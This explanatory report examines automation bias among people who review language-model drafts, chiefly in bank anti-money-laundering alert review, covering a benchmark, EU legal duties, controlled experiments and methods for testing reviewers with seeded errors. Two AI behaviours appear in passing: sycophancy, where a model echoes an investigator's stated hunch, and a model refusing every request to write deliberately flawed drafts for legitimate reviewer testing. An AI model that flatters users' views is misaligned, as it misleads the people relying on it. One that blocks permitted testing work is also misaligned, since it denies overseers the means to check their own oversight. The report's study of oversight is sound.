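Across all the models, 65% of attempts matched the human analysts' decision, but only 28% also left the accurate, defensible record required to pass. So when a model reached the expected decision, its written case was inadequate more than half the time. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because someone who reads the reasons carefully will often find faults in drafts that reach the right decision, and may come to think that such faults don't matter much.

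The models did worst on complicated cases. Their average pass rate was 13% on investigations involving ten or more counterparties (the people or companies on the other side of a customer's transactions). These cases also take a person longest to check.

Every model failed the same 24 cases, almost a third of the set. A bank that used a second model to check the first would probably have got another inadequate answer on those cases. The failures may not all have been wrong decisions, however, because a model could fail a case for a poor record alone.

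Eight of the 14 models missed escalations more often than they raised needless ones. This matters for review because an investigator takes a second look at a needless escalation, while a missed one reaches the reviewer as a proposal to close the alert, which is the answer the reviewer has come to expect.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. First, its answer key consists of human analysts' decisions, so every disagreement counted as the model's error, even though some analysts may have missed something or escalated out of caution, as the interviewed specialists described. The 65% therefore measures agreement with analysts whose own accuracy is unknown. Second, the figure depends on the mix of cases. In a bank's normal queue, where nearly every alert is a false alarm, the same models might agree with analysts far more often and still miss many of the alerts that matter.

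The other weakness is that Bretton AI has a commercial interest in general-purpose models scoring poorly. Its advertising uses different measures from its benchmark. Bretton AI says that Meso, a company that converts between ordinary money and digital assets, cut its alert-handling time by 90% and the number of false positives handled by people by 95%. These figures describe workload, but a buyer would also want to know how anyone established that the alerts people no longer handle were false, and how many were wrongly cleared.

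### What the EU AI Act asks

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the EU's AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider, the company that develops the system, must enable those people to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

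If a provider tried to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen warning, the warning would probably achieve very little. In the aviation research, an on-screen reminder to verify made no detectable difference.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the Act places the duty on the vendor, which has less control over automation bias than the bank does. The vendor can change the screen design and instructions, but the bank decides how many alerts each reviewer must finish, how much training they get and what they are held accountable for, all of which affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that a bank's duty to train and support its reviewers includes making them aware of the bias. They also argue that this awareness must have an effect because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a notice that changes nobody's behaviour would not be enough.

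That is a scholarly interpretation, and it will be a while before a court can consider it, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU published a law amending the Act on 24 July 2026, and the amendment took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

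Even then, Article 14 probably doesn't cover ordinary alert review. Software that isn't part of a regulated product is high-risk only if its use appears in Annex III. As adopted in 2024, that list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but it doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. Bagashvili writes that the Act treats AML systems as high-risk, but doesn't say which entry in the list would make them so. A tool that also performed a listed task, such as scoring loan applicants, could come under the Act. A bank should therefore get legal advice on its particular system rather than rely on a general statement either way.

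A provider can exempt even a listed use by deciding that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it leaves the real assessment to a person. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a person who over-relies on the system isn't making much of an assessment. The exemption depends on the person's judgement being independent, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that it is.

Enforcement would be hard too. One bad approval rarely proves bias, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Calling a decision biased also requires knowing what the right decision was, and for most AML alerts nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including what the reviewers had learned about the bias and when they made their decisions. An expert could doubt that a reviewer who approved 40 closures in 20 minutes had read the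 files, even without knowing whether any of the closures was wrong.

### Rules that apply to banks more directly

Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to make decisions using automated or AI processes. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions about customers, including whether to take on, refuse or drop a customer, and whether to increase or reduce the checks the bank applies to them. The person has to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, not just sign it.

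Closing an alert is not in itself one of those decisions. The rule mainly protects customers from being wrongly shut out by a machine, and gives much less protection against customers being wrongly cleared. A bank could have staff carefully review every account it proposes to close, let a model close alerts that nobody reads, and still comply fully with the rule. Other AML duties would still apply to those alerts, since the bank remains responsible when its software misses a launderer.

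When a decision harms a customer, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts basing it solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the court's approach. If reviewers approve whatever the model recommends, the decisions may still legally count as automated, even with a reviewer's signature.

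US examiners mainly look at how a bank reaches its decisions, so when a model drafts those decisions, the model and the staff who review its drafts are part of what examiners look at. Neither the FFIEC manual nor the October 2025 guidance on SARs was written with language models in mind. The guidance is lenient about how banks document decisions not to file. A bank that takes full advantage of this will save time, but it will keep few of the records that an expert, or its own managers, would need to find out whether reviewers were reading the drafts.

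### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green objects to this whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people generally can't do the oversight such policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it. When the algorithm then does harm, that person gets the blame instead of the vendor and the officials who chose the system. Green thinks an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting the algorithm into use.

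Green's argument about governments also applies well to banks. A compliance department may get approval for a model that misses a third of suspicious alerts on the understanding that analysts will review every alert it closes. If analysts catch few of those misses, the review has allowed a bad model into use and put an analyst's name on each wrong clearance.

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act answers Green, though they didn't write it as a reply. If the law requires effective oversight, a system that people can't oversee breaks the law, and having a reviewer doesn't legitimise it. The fault would lie with rules that accept any human signature, and the remedy would be to set stricter requirements for oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but they doubt that legislators would require such expensive tests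 for every high-risk system.

This answers Green in principle but depends on enforcement, which they expect to be difficult. Until someone tests the oversight, a bank with effective reviewers and a bank with careless ones can show a regulator much the same paperwork. Green has the stronger argument on this point. The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both call for evidence that the oversight works.

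They differ more over what to do when tests show that reviewers miss many of the model's errors. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of a model's wrong clearances. If the bank would have used the model anyway, those reviewers are worth having, because without them it would have caught none. If the bank approved the model only because it expected reviewers to catch nearly everything, that mistaken expectation has left it worse protected, and it should withdraw the model or limit it to alerts where a miss would do little harm. The comparison also has to include how well analysts do without the model. In the more realistic fraud experiment, analysts working from the data alone missed about half the fraud.

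## What happens when people review advice from language models

The fraud experiments couldn't isolate the effect of misleading advice. Researchers can do that by planting errors, so that they know which advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan this way in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically.

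Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

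Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Physicians given flawed advice also got the leading diagnosis right less often, in 76% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about twice the overall average gap. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger than the average gap.

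It is harder to say how much of the gap is automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger difference between the groups as a sign of stronger bias, but neither group worked without AI advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone, 90% with good advice and 70% with bad advice. Of the 20-point gap between good and bad advice, 15 points are the benefit of good advice, and only the five points lost to bad advice count as over-reliance.

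An earlier US trial with a similar scoring scheme did have an unaided group. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians using only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, close to the mean of 73.3% in the flawed-advice group. The comparison can't settle whether the bad advice merely cancelled out the good, because the physicians, trial conditions and type of average were different. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites some evidence of harm from a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

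The trial shows that bad advice can still do considerable damage after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Every participant had the training, so the trial doesn't show that it is useless. Institutions can't count on seniority either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which the most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. That study also lacks an unaided comparison, but the difference between the two groups of readers is large.

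### Security analysts and emails marked safe

A trial in computer security comes much closer to alert review and does include people working alone. Large organisations ask their staff to report phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Most reported emails are harmless, and an analyst must sort them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that gives a verdict on each email and writes a paragraph of reasons. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes and sells the agent.

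The trial recruited 167 professional security analysts, and each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and were accurately told that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

The agent had made no mistakes on this set of emails, so Bono created some. For a wrong clearance, Bono reversed the verdict on a phishing email and attached reasons the agent had written for a harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst received one wrong clearance and one false alarm.

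| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate with the agent | Analysts' error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts working alone missed 17% of the phishing emails that the agent wrongly cleared, while analysts with the agent missed 46%. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, by professionals doing their own kind of work. The aviation experiments left open what happens when an aid advises people to do nothing, and in this trial analysts followed that advice too readily.

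Bono's abstract correctly reports that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but the greater risk for a compliance department is rubber-stamping verdicts that something is not malicious.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each analyst saw only one wrong clearance. The order of the emails also differed between the groups. Analysts with the agent saw the emails it labeled malicious first, while the control group saw emails in random order. Some analysts with the agent may have paid less attention by the time they reached the wrong clearance, so the verdict and its reasons may not account for the whole difference. The result is still relevant because a bank that sorts its alerts by risk would have the same problem.

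Bono concludes that people should review only the emails the agent calls malicious, since they mostly agree with its other verdicts anyway. In the trial, the agent marked 20 emails in each queue "not malicious", and one of them was a phishing email, so the agent alone was right on 95% of them. Analysts who reviewed its verdicts were right on about 84%, and analysts who worked without the agent were right on about 66%. Review made the decisions less accurate overall because analysts reversed many more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

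The analysts still caught 54% of the wrong clearances, and without review nobody would have caught any. They raised about five false alarms for each phishing email they caught, so the review is worth having if missing an attack is more than five times as bad as raising a false alarm, leaving aside the analysts' time. A bank might well accept that ratio. But if only one closure in 200 were wrong, the same analysts would raise about 50 false alarms for each error they caught, and the review might no longer be worth having.

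Other agents may wrongly clear far more than the one in 20 assumed here. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 security alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a search returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place, so a reviewer who reads "no related activity found" needs to know what the agent looked for. A sixth design, which had a separate agent challenge each proposed decision and demanded stronger evidence for closing an alert, missed 3.1%.

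### Plausible errors and costly corrections

Content moderation resembles compliance because both require people to match ambiguous cases to legal rules. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the legal provision each post violated. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. A third had no AI help.

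Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. When the advice was wrong, 46% of people given a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those shown arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same AI mistake therefore led to many more wrong choices when it was presented as the recommended answer. The 28-point gap doesn't measure harm compared with working alone, because both groups had AI advice.

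Participants also handled wrong advice best when the AI pointed to an irrelevant provision and worst when it pointed to a closely related one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. Models reviewing money-laundering alerts mostly make the second kind of mistake, since their errors tend to be in judgement rather than in the data. Compliance staff know their rules better than these volunteers, who spent 10 to 15 minutes on the whole study, but compliance cases are also harder.

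In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to flag wrong figures and supply the right ones accepted more errors than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

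Reviewers already have less work to do when they agree with the model that an alert should be closed. A bank adds to that imbalance if it requires a written justification only from reviewers who overturn the model.

### When people resist the advice

People do not always defer to AI advice. The security analysts deferred when it was reassuring, but the education experts in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) deferred when it was harsh. The experts received student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark and were told that either a person or an AI had awarded it. When the mark was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they believed it came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

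Credibility may explain both results, since people in each case deferred more to the advice they had, or thought they had, more reason to believe. The researchers found that experts saw the algorithm as more capable when it marked harshly, which accounted for part of the effect. The security analysts had learned that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were much more reliable than its "malicious" ones. This is bad news for a bank whose model is right about nearly every closure, because its staff will trust closures most.

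Auditors sometimes trust AI-assisted advice too little. In one experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors received advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI. Those who had first thought about their weakest professional skills were more likely to discount good advice. They also considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were identical in every condition. Auditors who had thought about their strongest skills showed neither effect. The researchers interpret the discounting as self-protection by people whose expertise seems to be losing value.

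This is under-reliance, which an institution could easily mistake for careful review. Reviewers who feel threatened by a model might overturn many of its verdicts without being any better at spotting its errors. Because the advice came through a human specialist, the experiment doesn't show how auditors respond to a model directly.

One study in working clinics found no sign that physicians deferred to a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes from physicians whose patients hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so the study can't show how the physicians would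 have handled bad advice. Physicians who interview and examine a patient also have independent evidence that a reviewer reading a case file lacks.

### Whether the combination beats either alone

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing a verdict does.

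The finding is consistent with AI improving people's accuracy, because people can do better with a model than without it and still do worse than the model alone. On the emails the phishing agent marked as safe, people alone were right 66% of the time, the model alone 95% and the two together 84%. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* also notes that people who oversee an AI sometimes introduce errors into output that was correct.

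In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Some physicians must have ignored good advice or failed to get it out of the model, because over-reliance alone should have brought their scores much closer to the model's. The researchers had prompted the model carefully, while the physicians wrote their own questions, often with little experience. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a better model doesn't help physicians who can't get its best answers or don't use them.

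*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why combinations of people and AI disappoint. In this study of professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, although information unavailable to the AI did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own opinions. If a reviewer and a model reach the same conclusion from the same misleading note in a file, their agreement adds little evidence that the conclusion is right.

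So the same person can give a model's advice too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them. Telling reviewers to trust the model less would make the underweighting worse. This is also a reason to give them information the model didn't have, since that improved the radiologists' decisions.

People sometimes do clearly better with an algorithm's help than alone. In a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, child-protection workers used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help clients understand the rules for public benefits, answered questions 40% more accurately on average with a language-model chatbot and gained most on the hardest questions. However, their use of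 the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

These results are compatible with the meta-analysis because they compare people using software with unaided people, not with whichever of the two does better alone. They matter to an institution that can't legally or sensibly let the software decide alone, because its realistic alternative is an unaided worker. The child-protection trial is also stronger for measuring what happened to children, not just whether decisions matched an answer key.

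### How language models differ from older alarms

Four features of language models might make people defer to them more than to a cockpit alarm, but the evidence is uneven.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, but they relied more on a wrong answer with a consistent explanation than on one with no explanation. Adding sources worked better. It reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

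In the phishing trial, nearly half the analysts accepted wrong clearances even though the attached explanations described other emails. One genuine explanation from the agent, for a harmless email, cites professional branding, an unsubscribe option and the absence of suspicious requests, all of which a competent fraudster could imitate.

The even tone of language models is a less certain explanation. The agent wrote that all indicators pointed to a real attack in a phishing email and reported no indicators of malicious behaviour in a harmless one, sounding sure both times. People judge a colleague's confidence partly by how the colleague writes, so they lose a useful clue when a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. An alarm also sounds the same either way, but people don't expect it to express doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent, assured language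 plausible but says that none of the studies it found tested it directly. A direct test would keep the advice and the reasons the same and change only the tone.

There is good evidence that people start from a suggested answer when forming their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts for subjective qualities, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Subjective labels have no single right answer, so this shows that the suggestions influenced people, but not necessarily that they caused errors.

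In the same experiment, the model's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A bank that scores its model by how often reviewers confirm its verdicts would inflate the model's measured accuracy in the same way.

The evidence on complete written drafts is thinner. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who used AI tools to probe another AI system for harmful behaviour. They often kept the tools' assessments and draft reports largely unchanged. This alone doesn't show over-reliance, because keeping a good draft is sensible. A draft narrative could have a stronger effect than a one-word suggestion because it also determines which facts the reviewer thinks about, but this has not been established.

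The last feature, which has no counterpart in a cockpit, is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with opinions that users reveal in their questions. An investigator who asks "These look like ordinary takings, don't they?" may get a different answer from one who asks whether the deposits look structured. The phishing and moderation experiments couldn't detect this because the researchers had fixed the advice in advance. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues wrote their own questions, and some may have received answers that repeated their own hunches, but the researchers did not test for this. An effect on reviewers is therefore plausible but untested. If investigators make the same mistake as the radiologists, they will count the model's agreement as independent support for an opinion that came from their own question.

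## Testing whether reviewers defer too much

A bank can't assume that its own reviewers behave like the security analysts or physicians in these experiments, so it has to test them on its own cases. Most banks can already count how often reviewers approve the model's verdicts, but that figure is almost useless as a test when nearly all the verdicts are right, because careful reviewers would approve nearly all of them too.

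### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are truly suspicious. The model proposes to clear 9,000 alerts, including 30 of the suspicious ones. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of these errors misses six, while a careless reviewer who catches 20% misses 24. If neither reverses a correct clearance, the careful reviewer agrees with 99.7% of the proposed clearances and the careless one with 99.9%. Few managers would investigate that difference, although the careless reviewer lets through four times as many suspicious cases.

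A lower agreement rate wouldn't be reassuring either. Someone who reversed 24 clearances at random would have the same agreement rate as the careful reviewer and would probably catch none of the 30.

The same ambiguity affects systems already in use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but to tell whether they were still judging for themselves, an auditor would need to know what they did when the system was wrong.

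Some researchers instead set the target that people should accept advice about as often as it is right. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues object in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that people also need to know which advice to accept. In the bank example, the model's clearances are right 99.7% of the time, so the reviewer who reverses 24 at random meets the target exactly.

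### Splitting the overturn rate

The remedy is to calculate the overturn rate separately for wrong and right verdicts.

| Measure | Formula | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall overturn rate | Verdicts reversed ÷ all verdicts | 24 ÷ 9,000 = 0.27% | 6 ÷ 9,000 = 0.07% |
| Overturn rate when the model is wrong | Wrong verdicts reversed ÷ wrong verdicts | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |
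| Overturn rate when the model is right | Right verdicts reversed ÷ right verdicts | 0 ÷ 8,970 = 0% | 0 ÷ 8,970 = 0% |

The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on the denominator. According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, the most common experimental measure divides the number of wrong suggestions a person accepted by the total number of cases. In this example, that gives 0.07% for the careful reviewer and 0.27% for the careless one, and both rates look negligible.

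A single score that combines responses to right and wrong advice also hides problems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice, which they did in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Even a split overturn rate can't show whether the model caused a mistake. A reviewer who approves a wrong clearance might have closed the alert anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide first, then see the advice, then revise their decision if they wish. They calculate two ratios from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

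- Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves.

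The two ratios together suggest that people usually stuck with their own answers and could hardly tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong (they kept their own correct answer in the other 72% of cases). A bank that calculated only relative self-reliance would have mistaken this reluctance to switch for an ability to spot bad advice.

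The ratios leave out cases where the reviewer and the model independently make the same mistake. Excluding these cases is correct for measuring over-reliance, but each one is still a missed launderer. A bank therefore needs to measure how often reviewers overturn the model when it is wrong, which shows how safe the process is, as well as relative self-reliance, which shows how much of the risk comes from deference.

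Making reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict also changes how they work. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that it may reduce over-reliance by itself and can produce under-reliance. If reviewers normally see the verdict as soon as they open an alert, a test that uses this sequence will probably make them look more independent than they are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this kind of sequence and 20 tested novices instead of specialists or experienced AI users. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for testing a bank's own staff in their usual workflow.

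### Can't tell, or won't object?

Two reviewers can miss the same number of errors, one because they can't tell good verdicts from bad ones, and the other because they see the difference but object only when the case is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to analyse how people oversee AI.

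The theory assumes that every file leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt about the verdict. Wrong verdicts cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong verdicts look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer reverses a verdict when the doubt passes a personal threshold. Let H be the overturn rate when the model is wrong and F the overturn rate when it is right. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to people who check AI drafts:

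- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell wrong verdicts from right ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

| Reviewer | Wrong clearances reversed (H) | Correct clearances reversed (F) | d′ | c |
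|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 35% | 0.2% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| C | 35% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

B and C catch the same share of errors. But B can tell errors from correct answers as well as A can, and would catch more by objecting when less certain, so the bank should look at whatever discourages objections, such as a form that only people who disagree have to fill in. C is worse at telling errors from correct answers, so encouraging C to object more would mostly produce more needless reversals. C needs better information or training, or different work.

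None of this means that B is at fault. Over the 9,000 clearances, A would catch about 24 errors and needlessly reverse about 450 correct verdicts, while B would catch about 10 and needlessly reverse about 18. The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In the formula Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer should object when the evidence is more likely under a wrong verdict than under a right one by at least this factor:

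(right verdicts ÷ wrong verdicts) × (cost of a needless reversal ÷ cost of a missed error)

Here the first term is 8,970 ÷ 30, or 299. A's threshold is right for a bank that considers a missed error about 110 times as bad as a needless reversal, and B's for a bank that considers it about five times as bad. Most compliance departments would be closer to A, but they have to choose a ratio before they can say a reviewer defers too much.

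In the phishing trial described earlier, analysts working alone judged 83% of the emails that the agent wrongly cleared to be malicious, and 35% of those it correctly cleared. When they saw the agent's verdicts that the emails were safe, the figures fell to 54% and 14%. These rates give a d′ of 1.3 alone and 1.2 with the agent, and a c of −0.3 alone and 0.5 with the agent. The values are rough because each analyst saw only one wrong clearance. They suggest that the agent hardly affected the analysts' ability to tell malicious emails from safe ones, and mainly made them want more evidence before calling an email malicious.

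Some of that shift was sensible, since the analysts knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that someone with an automated aid does best with two thresholds, one for when the aid raises an alarm and one for when it doesn't. A change in c after a bank introduces a model therefore doesn't prove automation bias. The change becomes a problem when the new threshold is too high given the consequences of misses and false alarms.

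A bank that tests only accuracy can miss such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. AI recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or d′, but people who received them needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Participants with more relevant knowledge were better at the task, but their thresholds were no different from other participants'.

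The formulas need both H and F, so a test has to include right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The formulas also fail when either rate is exactly 0 or 100%, which often happens when a test has few cases. The usual correction adds half a case to the numerator and one to the denominator, so catching 10 of 10 errors counts as 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%.

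### Three versions of each case

A bank can test how the model's advice affects reviewers by showing different reviewers the same case with no verdict, a correct verdict or a wrong one. For an alert that should be escalated, a third of the reviewers get only the records, a third also get a draft that recommends escalating, and a third also get a draft that recommends closing. The groups switch conditions with each new case, so every reviewer works under all three but sees each case only once. This keeps differences in case difficulty and reviewer skill from distorting the comparison.

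The unaided group is essential because over-reliance is how much worse reviewers do with the wrong draft than with no draft. The trial of physicians in Pakistan had no unaided group, so it couldn't measure over-reliance.

Most of the AI's advice in the session should still be right. Schemmer and colleagues chose their hotel reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally 86% accurate. Reviewers who notice so many mistakes may become far more suspicious than they are at work. Adding cases with correct verdicts makes the session longer but more realistic.

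The aided and unaided conditions should also run at the same time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences, first without help and then with ten different forms of AI assistance. As the checkers gained practice, even the most effective form of assistance stopped helping. A bank that tested its staff unaided in January and with the model in June could not separate the model's effect from that of five months' experience.

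Before starting, the bank also has to decide how to score a reviewer who asks for a second opinion. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error. In AML, asking a senior colleague about a truly suspicious alert is much closer to a success, so it makes more sense to count it as one and report separately how often reviewers ask.

### An answer key the model hasn't influenced

The bank's past decisions are an unreliable answer key if reviewers made them with the model's help. Suppose the model wrongly cleared an alert last year and the reviewer approved it, so the alert is on file as "closed, not suspicious". If that decision goes into the answer key, the test will count a false alarm against a reviewer who correctly flags the alert. If reviewers deferred more last year, both they and the model will appear to perform better this year.

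A safer method is to have two experienced investigators review each case from the bank's original records, without seeing the model's draft, the earlier decision or each other's answer. A third person settles disagreements. Decisions from before the bank introduced the model can help with choosing cases, but someone should recheck them because the earlier staff also made mistakes.

Some cases will still have no clear answer because they depend on a customer's intent. The bank should leave these out of the overturn rates but can still learn from them. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that when nobody can establish the correct outcome, researchers should examine how people reached their decision. An assessor could note whether the reviewer found the one record that counted against the draft, whatever the reviewer then decided.

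### Seeding errors into the ordinary queue

To learn how reviewers behave on a busy workday, the bank has to place seeded errors among their real alerts, because an experiment in a separate session shows only how they behave when they know they are being tested. Airports already do something similar when they insert fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage, partly to keep screeners attentive.

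The best seeded errors are copies of wrong clearances the model made, with the identifying details changed. If the bank doesn't have enough of these, it has to invent others. Telling a model to write a false draft may not work. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people use AI, found that their model refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, and they copy the types of error that published studies have found in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and missing facts.

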